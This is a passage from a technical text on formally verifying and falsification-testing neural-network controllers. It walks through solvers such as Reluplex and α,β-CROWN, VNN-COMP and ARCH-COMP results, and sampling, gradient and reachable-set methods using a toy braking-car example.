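Earlier tools built for neural networks could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex settled most of the ten ACAS Xu rules from the previous section, finding counterexamples to rules 2 and 8.

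Checking rule 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network, but the 41 proofs of rule 1 took nearly 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. Checking rule 6 took 50 hours on a single network.

Finding a counterexample sometimes took longer than proving that none existed. The solver took an average of 39 minutes to find each of the 35 counterexamples to rule 2, but less than 8 minutes to prove that the rule held on the one remaining network. The counterexample to rule 8, which exposed a real error in the network, took 11 hours to find.

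### Bounding a whole box at once

The most successful current tools calculate limits on the network's output over a whole box of inputs, meaning a range of values for each input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the method behind α,β-CROWN, an open-source verifier. The tool computes a lower bound, a number that the output cannot fall below anywhere in the box. If the rule requires a positive output and the lower bound is positive, the rule holds on the whole box.

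To get the bound, the tool places each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If x cannot change sign, the ReLU is already linear and the tool uses it as it is.

Take the toy car at speeds from 4 to 6 and gaps from 0 to 30. The speed unit is always on and outputs v − 2. The input of the gap unit lies between −10 and 20, so its upper line is 20 × (p − 10 + 10)/30, or 2p/3. The score subtracts the gap unit, so an upper line for that unit gives a lower bound for the score:

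score ≥ v − 2 − 2p/3.

The right side is lowest at v = 4 and p = 30, where it is −18, so this does not prove that the car always brakes. The car need not always brake, because with 30 metres of room it can safely keep its speed.

The toy rule requires the car to brake only if keeping speed is unsafe, so for each box the tool has to show that the score is positive or that keeping speed is safe. Keeping speed is safe if the margin p − v − v²/10 is not negative. This margin is the distance left after a second at constant speed and then a full stop. Li and colleagues handle such an "or" by computing a lower bound for each expression and accepting the box if either bound is positive.

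If neither is, the tool cuts the box in two and computes new bounds for each half, a method called branch and bound. To choose which input to cut, the tool can multiply the width of each input's range by that input's coefficient in the linear bound. In the first toy box this gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the speed and 30 × 2/3 = 20 for the gap, so the tool cuts the gap range. The table shows the full search, in which the speed range stays between 4 and 6.

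| Gap (m) | Lower bound on score | Lower bound on margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | −18 | −9.6 | Split |
| 15 to 30 | −18 | 5.4 | Keeping speed is safe |
| 0 to 15 | −3 | −9.6 | Split |
| 0 to 7.5 | 2 | −9.6 | The car brakes |
| 7.5 to 15 | −3 | −2.1 | Split |
| 7.5 to 11.25 | 0.75 | −2.1 | The car brakes |
| 11.25 to 15 | −3 | 1.65 | Keeping speed is safe |

Seven boxes are enough to prove the rule for every speed from 4 to 6 and every gap up to 30 metres. Smaller boxes also bring the lines closer to the ReLUs. At p = 10, for example, the gap unit outputs 0, while the upper line is at 6.67 for the full range and at 0.83 for gaps between 7.5 and 11.25.

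In a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, using the lower line where the output adds a ReLU and the upper line where the output subtracts it. It then substitutes the previous layer's formulas and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain.

The backward method keeps track of how quantities depend on each other, which plain interval arithmetic does not. For speeds v from 4 to 6, ReLU(v − 2) − v is always −2, and the backward method gives this value. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of the two terms, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6, so it gives a range from −4 to 0.

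The α in the tool's name is the slope of the lower line, which the tool adjusts for each ReLU to get the best bound. The β refers to a way of including conditions such as "this ReLU is on" in the bounds, which lets the tool split on ReLUs as well as on inputs.

A negative lower bound does not prove that a failing input exists, because the lines may be too loose. α,β-CROWN therefore also tests concrete inputs. It first runs a quick gradient attack, then tries to prove the rule with a single pass of bounds and no splits, and then tests more inputs inside the smaller boxes.

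One pass takes about as much computation as the network's gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues contrast this with SMT and mixed-integer solvers, which typically make little use of such hardware.

### What each answer allows one to conclude

A "sat" answer should come with a counterexample, which anyone can check without trusting the solver. The counterexample does not show whether the rule was sensible.

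An "unsat" answer gives no input to test, so it is only as reliable as the solver. It also proves the rule only for the searched domain. For example, the proof for the toy car at 4 to 6 metres per second is correct, but the same controller crashes the car at 10 metres per second.

"Unknown" means that the solver stopped without settling the query, often because its bounds were too loose. Sometimes further splitting does not help. For example, the toy rule holds for speeds from 4 up to exactly √80, but both the score and the margin are zero at v = √80 and p = √80 + 8. No box containing this state has a positive lower bound on either, however small the box, so the search in the table above would never finish on that domain, although exact algebra settles the case at once.

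Many tools report unsat as "verified" and sat as "falsified". A timeout establishes neither, and even a long search without a counterexample is not reliable evidence of safety. With a ten-hour limit, Reluplex would have missed the error behind rule 8.

### The current tools

The annual competition for neural-network verifiers, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. Each benchmark is a set of related queries, and all benchmarks count equally toward the final score.

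Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025, with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. The next round had thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in its main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and settled 94% of the queries.

The table lists the tools ranked in 2025 and two newcomers. Its last two columns show how many correct answers each tool gave in 2026 on ACAS Xu and on cersyve, a set of control problems. Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that a tool uses to enclose all the values a layer can produce.

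| Tool | Main method | Place 2025 | Place 2026 | ACAS Xu (of 186) | cersyve (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1 | 1 | 186 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, set shapes, integer programming | – | 2 | 186 | 12 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 3 | 3 | 186 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style conflict learning with bounds | 2 | 4 | 183 | 12 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 5 | 177 | 5 |
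| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 4 | 6 | 184 | 11 |
| SuperSimple | Gradient attack, then bounds without splits | – | 9 | 92 | 6 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 | 11 | 183 | 3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 7 | 12 | 157 | 6 |

Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It finished 65 points behind the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answer from it in the main track.

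The ACAS Xu benchmark still uses the ten rules from 2017. Three tools answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. Much of the gain comes from better algorithms, but the hardware is also newer. The rules hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. Reluplex found 36 counterexamples, but it had fewer queries to answer because the competition applies rules 1 to 4 to all 45 networks.

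SuperSimple is a baseline solver that tries an attack, computes bounds once and then stops without splitting. It settled about half of the ACAS Xu queries, which shows how much solvers depend on splitting for the rest.

Other benchmarks test more directly whether a controller keeps a machine safe. In cersyve, each network file combines a controller, the machine's equations of motion and a safety certificate. The certificate is a learned function that marks some states as safe. The solver searches for a marked state that violates the safety constraints or leads out of the marked set at the next step. This is the controlled-invariant-set rule from the previous section, applied to a learned set. Six of the twelve certificates passed and six failed.

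LSNC-ReLU concerns a controller for a small drone. If a learned function of the state falls at every step, the drone is proven to settle at its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool solved more than 9.

A new benchmark for adaptive cruise control has nonlinear rules, which only version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can express. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 of its queries, and Vibecheck and PyRAT settled 49 each. Another new benchmark tests whether ACAS Xu scores rise or fall consistently as an input changes, which requires two copies of the network in one query. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its rules.

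### Why some queries take so long

Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple rules for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem with that property. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Checking a proposed failing input is easy because it takes one run of the network. Finding one is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle whose conditions look like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The network takes x, y and z as inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(y − x − z) outputs 1 if the condition is broken and 0 if it is met. To rule out fractions, the network also outputs x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1 and zero only at the two ends, and does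 the same for y and z. A query that requires all these outputs to be 0 or less has a solution exactly when the puzzle does, so a solver that was fast on every ReLU network would be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark built on this idea, with puzzles of up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 of its queries in 2026. NP-completeness is about the hardest cases, and many queries in practice are much easier.

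In practice, the amount of computation a query takes depends mainly on how many ReLUs could be either on or off in the searched domain, because each of them can double the number of cases. The size of the network sets an upper limit on the number of cases, but most of them may never arise. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network in its proofs of rule 1, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

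A program called Relusplitter can make a network harder to verify without changing its outputs, by rewriting it to have more undecided ReLUs. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, but PyRAT, which had settled every ACAS Xu query, settled only 94.

The number of inputs most affects tools that split the input domain. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten parts produces 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can handle. Dividing the 3,072 input values of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image the same way would produce 10^3072 boxes. For networks with that many inputs, tools split on ReLUs instead.

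Wide input ranges leave more ReLUs undecided and move the bounding lines further from each ReLU's true output. For the toy car at speeds from 0 to 10, the upper line of the speed unit is up to 1.6 above the true output. For speeds from 1 to 3, the largest gap is 0.5, and for speeds from 4 to 6 it is zero because the unit is always on.

A narrow input range can make even a large network manageable. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robot vision, has networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but its queries let the camera move only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a tiny angle. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 queries. But all but two tools failed almost completely on the drone benchmark, which has only 275 parameters and six inputs.

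## Searching by sampling and by gradient

A solver may need minutes or hours to settle a query, while a small network runs on one input in a tiny fraction of a second. Trying many concrete inputs before starting a proof is therefore worthwhile, even though finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

### Random samples

The simplest search draws each input at random from its range, runs the network and checks the result against the rule. Its chance of success depends on how much of the domain the failure set covers. The toy car's domain, with gaps up to 30 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, has an area of 300. The failures at high speed cover about 1.04 of this and those at 2 metres per second or less cover 2, so the failure set covers 1.0% of the domain.

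A hundred uniform samples all miss the unsafe region with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.36. They all miss its high-speed part, which covers only 0.35% of the sampled space, with probability 0.71. A tester needs 866 samples for a 95% chance of hitting that part at least once.

Nobody knows the size of a real network's failure set, but the same calculation can give an upper limit on the failure rate. If a share r of the inputs fail, N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − r)^N. This drops below 5% once r exceeds about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after N samples without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. A hundred passing samples of the toy car would give a limit of 3%, which is correct but three times the true rate. If the 1.5 million simulated encounters mentioned earlier had all passed, the limit would have been two in a million.

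The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the samples. The toy controller never fails at speeds from 4 to 6 metres per second, so a million samples from that range would all pass and give a failure rate below three in a million, even though the car crashes at 10 metres per second. A well-chosen range makes failures easier to find. If the tester draws only speeds from 8 to 10 and gaps from 10 to 30, the high-speed failures make up 2.6% of the domain, and a hundred samples miss them with probability 0.07 instead of 0.71.

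### Samples that spread out

Independent samples form clumps and leave gaps. A low-discrepancy sequence is a fixed list of points chosen to fill the domain more evenly. The best-known is the Sobol sequence. In two dimensions, its first four points fall one in each quarter of the domain, and its first 16 fall one in each cell of a four-by-four grid. Later points fill the gaps between them.

On the toy car, with the first coordinate scaled to the gap and the second to the speed, the first 17 Sobol points are harmless. The 18th, at p = 17.8125 and v = 9.6875, is a failure. The score there is −0.125, so the car keeps its speed, and a second later it has 8.1 metres left but needs 9.4 to stop. Finding a failure this early was partly luck, since 18 random samples would have had a 17% chance of finding one. The 3/N bound doesn't apply to Sobol points, because they are not independent.

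Spacing samples evenly helps less as the number of inputs grows. With 30 inputs, just cutting each range in half creates more than a billion cells.

### Following the slope

Sampling makes no use of near misses. A gradient search does, but it needs one number that measures how far an input is from breaking the rule. For the toy car, this can be the larger of two quantities: the braking score and the margin p − v − v²/10. If both are negative, the car keeps its speed and can no longer stop afterwards. (A hit must also satisfy p ≥ v²/10, or the crash was unavoidable anyway.)

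Projected gradient descent, or PGD, tries to push this number below zero. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the number changes with each input.
2. Move every input by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the number. The common version uses only the sign of each slope, not its size.
3. If an input has left its permitted range, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.

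Here is a run that starts at v = 7 and p = 25 and moves by 1 each time.

| Step | Speed | Gap | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 25 | −10 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 24 | −8 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 23 | −6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | −3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 19 | −1 | −1 |

The margin is the larger number until the last step, so the search keeps raising the speed and shrinking the gap. From step 4 on, the projection holds the speed at its limit of 10. After six steps the search finds a counterexample, in which the car keeps its speed and, a second later, has 9 metres left but needs 10.

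A search that starts at v = 5 and p = 12 gets stuck alternating between two states. At (5, 12) the margin is 4.5 and the score is 1, so the search lowers the margin by moving to (6, 11). There the margin is 1.4 and the score is 3, so it lowers the score by moving back to (5, 12). Smaller steps would not help, because each step changes speed and gap by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum therefore stays at 17, and every high-speed failure has a sum above 25.

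Small steps proportional to the slopes, rather than based only on their signs, would gradually move the search towards higher speeds and eventually reach a failure. The usual remedy is cruder and consists of restarting from many random points in the hope that one leads to a better result. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that gradient descent is fast but typically finds only a local minimum. Unlike PGD, the optimiser in α,β-CROWN also computes certified lower bounds, so its user can see how much lower the true minimum might be.

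### Searching a black box

PGD needs the network's gradient, whereas black-box optimisation needs only its outputs and so works on any program that turns inputs into numbers. SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das at IIT Gandhinagar, uses black-box optimisation.

The 2025 competition version, described by Kaulen and colleagues, first runs the network on Sobol points. It then refines the points with the highest and lowest outputs using L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every input within its range. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, Das added a particle swarm, in which candidate points move through the domain, drawn towards the best points found so far. The new version also searches near each optimum for the boundary where the rule starts to fail.

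The design is based on the assumption that violations are most likely near the extremes of the output. This is reasonable for a rule such as "the output stays below 5", but it is a poor guide for the toy car, where scores run from −20 to 8 and every failure scores between −2 and 0. In that case, the first pass over the Sobol points would have to find the failure.

SobolBox can also return "unsat" when a violation would need an output outside the range its search has found. That range can be too narrow, and the tool's description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On the first 18 Sobol points, the toy score never exceeds 7.375, so a tool that stopped there would wrongly rule out a score of 7.5, although the true maximum is 8. Refinement would correct this error because the score's slope is easy to follow, but on a network with many peaks it can end at one that isn't the highest.

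In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers accepted 204 of these unsat answers. But on one benchmark of image generators, SobolBox answered all 21 queries and got two wrong, and the penalties wiped out the points for its 19 accepted answers.

### Why verifiers search first

Trying to prove a rule that fails wastes effort, so most verifiers look for a failure first. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, starts by running the network on a fixed number of samples. The tool computes the set of possible outputs only if none of the samples breaks the rule, using a coarse approximation, then a finer one, and finally an exact calculation where feasible.

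The time saved can be large. α,β-CROWN took a third to half a second on each of the first failing ACAS Xu queries of the 2026 competition, while its proofs on the same benchmark mostly took around two seconds. The difference was far greater for SobolBox, which found some failures in under half a second but took about 66 seconds on a typical query that it declared safe.

The baseline tool SuperSimple finds all its counterexamples with a plain PGD attack, because its bounds can only prove rules. In the main track it found 1,007 failures and completed 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 failures and completed 1,982 proofs. Finding failures seems easier than proving rules. However, a single benchmark of sentence classifiers accounts for 662 of the failures each tool found. Without it, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520.

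The best kind of search depends on the network. The table shows how many valid counterexamples each of three tools found in 2026, beside the highest number that any tool found.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Highest | NNV | SobolBox | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 662 | 645 | 203 | 662 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 33 | 12 | not entered | 33 |
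| Logic puzzles | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 34 |
| Power-grid networks | 22 to 402 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With five inputs, SobolBox found more failures than the gradient attack, but with 3,072 inputs, the attack found nearly three times as many as NNV. Some of NNV's counterexamples may come from its later calculations rather than its samples, so its count is an upper limit on what sampling found. On a new cruise-control benchmark, NNV found one failure, while n2v, a successor that adds PGD, found 16. This also suggests that gradients help, although the two tools differ in other ways too.

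Because the logic puzzles rule out fractions, their failures are isolated points, and a uniform draw from the whole range has no chance of hitting one. SobolBox therefore rounds its samples to 0 or 1, and in this mode it never returns unsat.

The power-grid row shows that attacks can miss failures. The benchmark's designers chose the size of the input changes by testing whether simple PGD could easily find a failure, and kept settings where it could not. Three tools still found six failures among the benchmark's 69 queries, while SuperSimple found none.

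### Failures that attacks miss

Even the highest number in such a table includes only failures that somebody found. To measure how many failures attacks miss, researchers need networks whose failures they know in advance.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains such networks, made by planting the failures. The networks assign lists of 10 to 75 random numbers to one of two classes. The rule is local robustness, meaning that the class must not change when each number shifts by at most 0.2, or 0.5 in some versions. For each of 26 networks, the team chose ten examples and picked one point near a corner of the box of permitted shifts around each. The network was meant to give the wrong class at that point and the right class everywhere else in the box. Another ten examples per network had no planted failure, so that verifier developers could not assume that every query fails.

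The training loss has two conflicting parts. The first trains the network to give the wrong class at the planted points, but only until that class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the failure easier to find. The second is adversarial training, which runs PGD attacks throughout and trains the network to give the right class at every point they reach.

This second part didn't work well at first because learning to resist the latest attack points undid what the network had learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues then trained on the attack points from up to 300 recent rounds at once. In tests on one architecture, networks trained only on the latest points hid no failures, while those trained on 300 rounds hid an average of between 5.8 and 10 out of 10. Limiting the lead to 0.01 mattered almost as much, since the average was at most 1.2 without it.

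All 260 planted points ended up in the wrong class. The team then attacked every box with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks found a failure in 54 boxes and none in the other 206 (79%), which are the only ones the benchmark keeps.

This miss rate shouldn't be expected on an ordinary controller, because the training was designed to defeat PGD. But it shows that even a very thorough attack can miss a failure in the box it searches. One reason is that the failing regions are tiny. On one network with 25 inputs and permitted shifts of 0.5, a planted point was on average 0.00026 away from an input that the network classifies correctly. If the failing region were a cube reaching that far in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box, so random sampling would almost never find it. Adversarial training also removes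 the slopes that would lead a gradient search to these regions.

Verifiers do more than run an attack, but the four that the team tested, with a limit of 100 seconds per query, also missed most of the hidden failures, and some declared failing networks safe. Newer tools do better. On a fresh set of 60 such queries in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 failures and Vibecheck found 39, while SuperSimple, which uses only PGD, found none.

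## Searching over many steps of control

A search for single bad decisions can return a state that the machine never reaches. Whether the toy car reaches one of its failure states depends on where it starts and what the controller does beforehand. A closed-loop search therefore looks for a start state from which the controller's decisions lead to a violation.

### A harmless decision, then a fatal one

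If every run starts at 10 metres per second with a gap of 20 to 30 metres, the car crashes exactly when the starting gap is at least 28 metres and below 30 metres. The table shows a run with a starting gap of 29 metres.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 10 | −11 | Keep speed (harmless) |
| 1 | 19 | 10 | −1 | Keep speed (unsafe) |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 8 | Brake (too late) |
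| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | Brake (too late) |

After the first decision, the car has 19 metres left and needs 10 to stop. After the second, it has only 9 metres left and can't avoid the crash. The mistake comes 2.4 seconds before the impact. By the time of the impact, the controller is braking as it should, so inspecting only its last decision would not reveal the mistake.

Runs that start below 28 metres are safe because the gap is below 18 metres after one second, and the controller then brakes until the car stops. From exactly 30 metres, the car stops with no gap left. If every run started between 20 and 27 metres, the car would never crash, even though the controller's failure set would be unchanged.

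Runs that start at 10 metres per second also never reach the failures at 2 metres per second or less, because the car is moving at 10, 5 or 0 at every decision. Other starts do reach them. At v = 7 and p = 14, the score is 5 − 4 = 1, so the car brakes for one second, which leaves it at 2 metres per second with a gap of 9.5 metres. The score is now 0, so the controller never brakes again, and the car hits the obstacle in the sixth second. With 1.5 metres left, the car could still have stopped within 0.4 metres, so only the last of its five decisions to keep speed is unsafe.

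### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking turns a whole run into one solver query. It works in four steps:

1. Copy the network's constraints once for every decision.
2. Connect each copy to the next with the equations of motion.
3. Require the first state to lie in the start range and the last state to break the rule.
4. Solve the query. If it has no solution, add another decision and try again.

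For the toy car starting at 10 metres per second, let b be 1 if the car brakes in a given second and 0 if it doesn't. The connecting equations are

next gap = p − v + 2.5b
next speed = v − 5b.

The query "the gap is below zero" has no solution with one, two or three decisions. With four decisions it has a solution, for example a starting gap of 29 metres. The four-decision query contains eight ReLUs and so has up to 4⁴ = 256 activation patterns. Each further second multiplies that number by four.

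Knowing the losing set shortens the search. If the last condition is p < v²/10 instead of p < 0, the solver finds the failure after two decisions, because the car is already in the losing set by then.

In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues described an early attempt to check a neural controller over several steps in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. The network balanced a pole on a cart that moved along a rail, choosing the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds. Approximating the motion over one 20-millisecond interval took ten rounds of calculation and more than 400 constraints. Within its 15-minute limit, the solver could handle at most three decisions, or 0.06 seconds of motion.

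The team then built the network and the physics into the solver as single operations, which left only five variables per step: the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole, and the force. On a simple query about which states the cart could reach, the solver now covered 500 decisions (10 seconds of motion) in 75 seconds. On a harder query, which required reasoning backwards from a given set of states, the longest test had 10 decisions.

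This solver stores an interval for each variable and removes values that cannot be part of a solution. Rounding widens the intervals a little at each operation, and across 500 decisions the errors grew so much that the team had to use 1,024-bit precision. The solver can also stop without a conclusive answer. It then returns a small box in which each constraint can be satisfied separately, but possibly not all at the same point.

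### Scoring simulated runs

Simulating a run takes much less computation than solving for one. Falsification methods simulate many runs and give each a score, called robustness, which measures how close the run came to breaking the rule. The score is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it.

The score follows from the rule, which the tester writes in a temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always" and "at some point":

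- for "x is always above c", the score is the smallest value of x − c during the run
- for "x is above c at some point", it is the largest value of x − c
- for "A and B" it is the smaller of the two scores, and for "A or B" the larger
- for "not A" it is the score of A with its sign reversed

An optimiser picks a start state, simulates the run, computes the score and uses it to choose the next start. It stops when it finds a negative score or reaches its simulation limit.

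For the toy car, the score for the rule "the gap is never below zero" is the smallest gap during the run. The gap can become negative because the simulation continues past the obstacle. When the car starts at 10 metres per second, the score is the starting gap minus 20 if that gap is below 28 metres, and the starting gap minus 30 if it is 28 metres or more.

This score leads a downhill search the wrong way. From a starting gap of 25 metres, the score is 5 and falls as the gap shrinks, so the search moves towards 20 metres, where the score is 0, and gets stuck. The failures are in the other direction, beyond 28 metres, where the score jumps from almost 8 to −2. A starting gap chosen uniformly at random has a 20% chance of causing a failure. Falsification tools therefore mix random moves with downhill ones. S-TaLiRo, a widely used tool, samples at random and sometimes accepts a run with a higher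 score to escape local minima such as the one at 20 metres.

Many machines also face disturbances during a run, such as sensor errors or the manoeuvres of another aircraft. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on ACAS X, searches for the most likely disturbances that cause a failure. A reinforcement-learning or tree-search algorithm chooses the disturbances one step at a time. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

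Suppose the toy car's brakes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given second. The car, starting at 10 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres, crashes if its brakes fail when it first tries to use them. The reward for that run is about ln(0.001) = −6.9, while the reward for a crash with two failed seconds is about −13.8, so the search ranks the first crash higher.

### Steering a run towards a target

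The optimisers above learn only from the score. A simulated run also contains information about how its end moves when its start moves. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022), a method for exploring a machine's states, uses this information by training a second neural network to predict the relation in reverse. Given a small desired change in the state at time t, the network predicts which direction the start has to move.

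The search picks a point in the unsafe set and the time at which a first run comes closest to it. It then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the difference between the state of the run at that time and the target.
2. Take a fraction s of this difference and use the learned network to convert it into a change of the start state. If the new start lies outside the permitted range, move it back to the nearest permitted one.
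3. After p such changes, simulate a new run to correct accumulated errors.

With perfect predictions, each new simulation would multiply the remaining distance by 1 − sp. On one test system, with s = 0.1 and p = 1, reducing the distance from 0.43 to 0.004 would take 45 simulations by this formula. The actual search took 52. In theory, prediction errors slow the approach and may prevent the search from closing the distance completely.

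The convergence proof assumes that the distance between two runs stays within fixed multiples of the distance between their starts. The toy controller breaks this assumption because it switches abruptly between braking and keeping speed. At 10 metres per second, two runs that start a centimetre apart, at 27.99 and 28 metres, are about 10 metres apart after four seconds.

Goyal and colleagues compared NExG with S-TaLiRo on 20 control systems, most of them with neural controllers from standard benchmarks. The final score, averaged over 250 searches per system, was negative on 17 systems for NExG and on 9 for S-TaLiRo. On a unicycle model, NExG used an average of 4 simulations and S-TaLiRo 81. These counts exclude the 440 runs needed to train NExG's network, which is far more than the 100 or 150 simulations S-TaLiRo was allowed per search. NExG's advantage is therefore clearest when a tester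 checks many rules on the same system, because the trained network doesn't depend on the rule.

The two methods can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no failure in 100 simulations, but NExG, given the best of those runs, found a counterexample on its fourth simulation.

### Enclosing every run

Reachable-set analysis follows all possible runs at once. It begins with a set that contains every start state and bounds the network's output over that set, much as α,β-CROWN does for a box. It then uses these bounds and the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the machine could be in up to the next decision. If none of the successive sets contains an unsafe state, no run breaks the rule within the time limit.

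The sets usually include states the system can't reach, so the analysis may fail to certify a safe controller. For example, every run of the toy car that starts at 8 metres per second with a gap of 15 to 17 metres is safe and ends at least 1.6 metres short of the obstacle.

With one box for all runs, the analysis goes as follows.

| After | States that runs reach | Enclosing box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Speed 3 with gap 9.5 to 10.5, or speed 8 with gap 8 to 9 | Speed 3 to 8, gap 8 to 10.5 |
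| 2 seconds | Speed 0 with gap 8.6 to 9.6, or speed 3 with gap 2.5 to 3.5 | Speed 0 to 3, gap 2.5 to 9.6 |

In the first second, cars with a gap below 16 metres brake and the others keep their speed. In the next second, all of them brake. The second box also contains cars moving at 1 or 2 metres per second, which the controller lets roll into the obstacle. No run has these speeds, but the analysis cannot rule them out, so it returns "unknown".

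Splitting the starts at a gap of 16 metres makes both analyses succeed. All cars in the first group brake immediately and all cars in the second wait one second, so the speeds within each group stay equal. Using a more precise convex shape instead would not help, since any convex set that contains speeds of 0 and 3 also contains the speeds between them.

For most machines, the shape used to enclose the possible states matters too. A box ignores how speed and gap depend on each other, so the error grows with every step. Current tools use shapes that track these dependencies, such as zonotopes, or Taylor models, which describe the state by a polynomial plus a small error interval.

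### Four tools on twelve problems

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural controllers. Sasaki and colleagues report that the category had four entrants and twelve benchmarks in 2026. The table gives the results on eleven of the benchmarks. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
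|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds for two |
| Unicycle | Holds | Holds | Holds | – |
| Single pendulum | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Attitude control | Holds | Holds | Holds | Contradictory |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | Holds | Holds | – |
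| Double pendulum, more robust controller | Fails | Fails | Fails | – |
| Airplane | Fails | Fails | Fails | – |
| Quadrotor | Holds | Holds | Unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | Holds | Holds | Unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | Holds for a smaller start range | Unknown | – | – |

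The "more robust" double-pendulum controller must stay within tighter limits than the other controller, so the result does not show that it is worse.

In several unsolved cases, the controller may well be safe. Simulated docking runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows too large to be useful. Docking is difficult partly because the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the safety rule nonlinear. JuliaReach can prove the docking rule if the range of starting velocities is halved. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needs a start range a hundred times narrower in each direction, although CORA proves the full case in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proves the full case, but it must divide the start range into 1,024 boxes and takes almost an hour.

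The training method also affects how easy a controller is to certify. The robust navigation controller learned from whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA takes 2.3 seconds to prove the rule for this controller and 412 seconds for the standard one.

The odd results of immrax have a different cause. The other tools model a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. immrax models one that reacts continuously, which changes the system being analysed, and in that system the single pendulum does break its rule. For attitude control, the tool's result table lists a failure, but the accompanying text claims a proof. A year earlier, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) noted disparities on the same two benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

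The search for a violation usually begins with simulation. But a simulator of continuous motion makes small errors at every time step, so these errors might explain a run that barely breaks the rule. CORA simulates random runs first, and if one breaks the rule, it computes a reachable set around that run. JuliaReach chooses a starting point itself and computes a reachable set around the run from there. If the whole set is outside the safe region at some moment, the violation is certain. JuliaReach confirmed a failure of the airplane controller this way within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds of flight, with every variable starting at the highest value in its range.

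### The VerticalCAS results

The twelfth benchmark is the closed-loop version of VerticalCAS from the first section, whose rule covers ten steps and every acceleration the pilot may choose. After most advisories the pilot has three accelerations to choose from, so each start can have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices.

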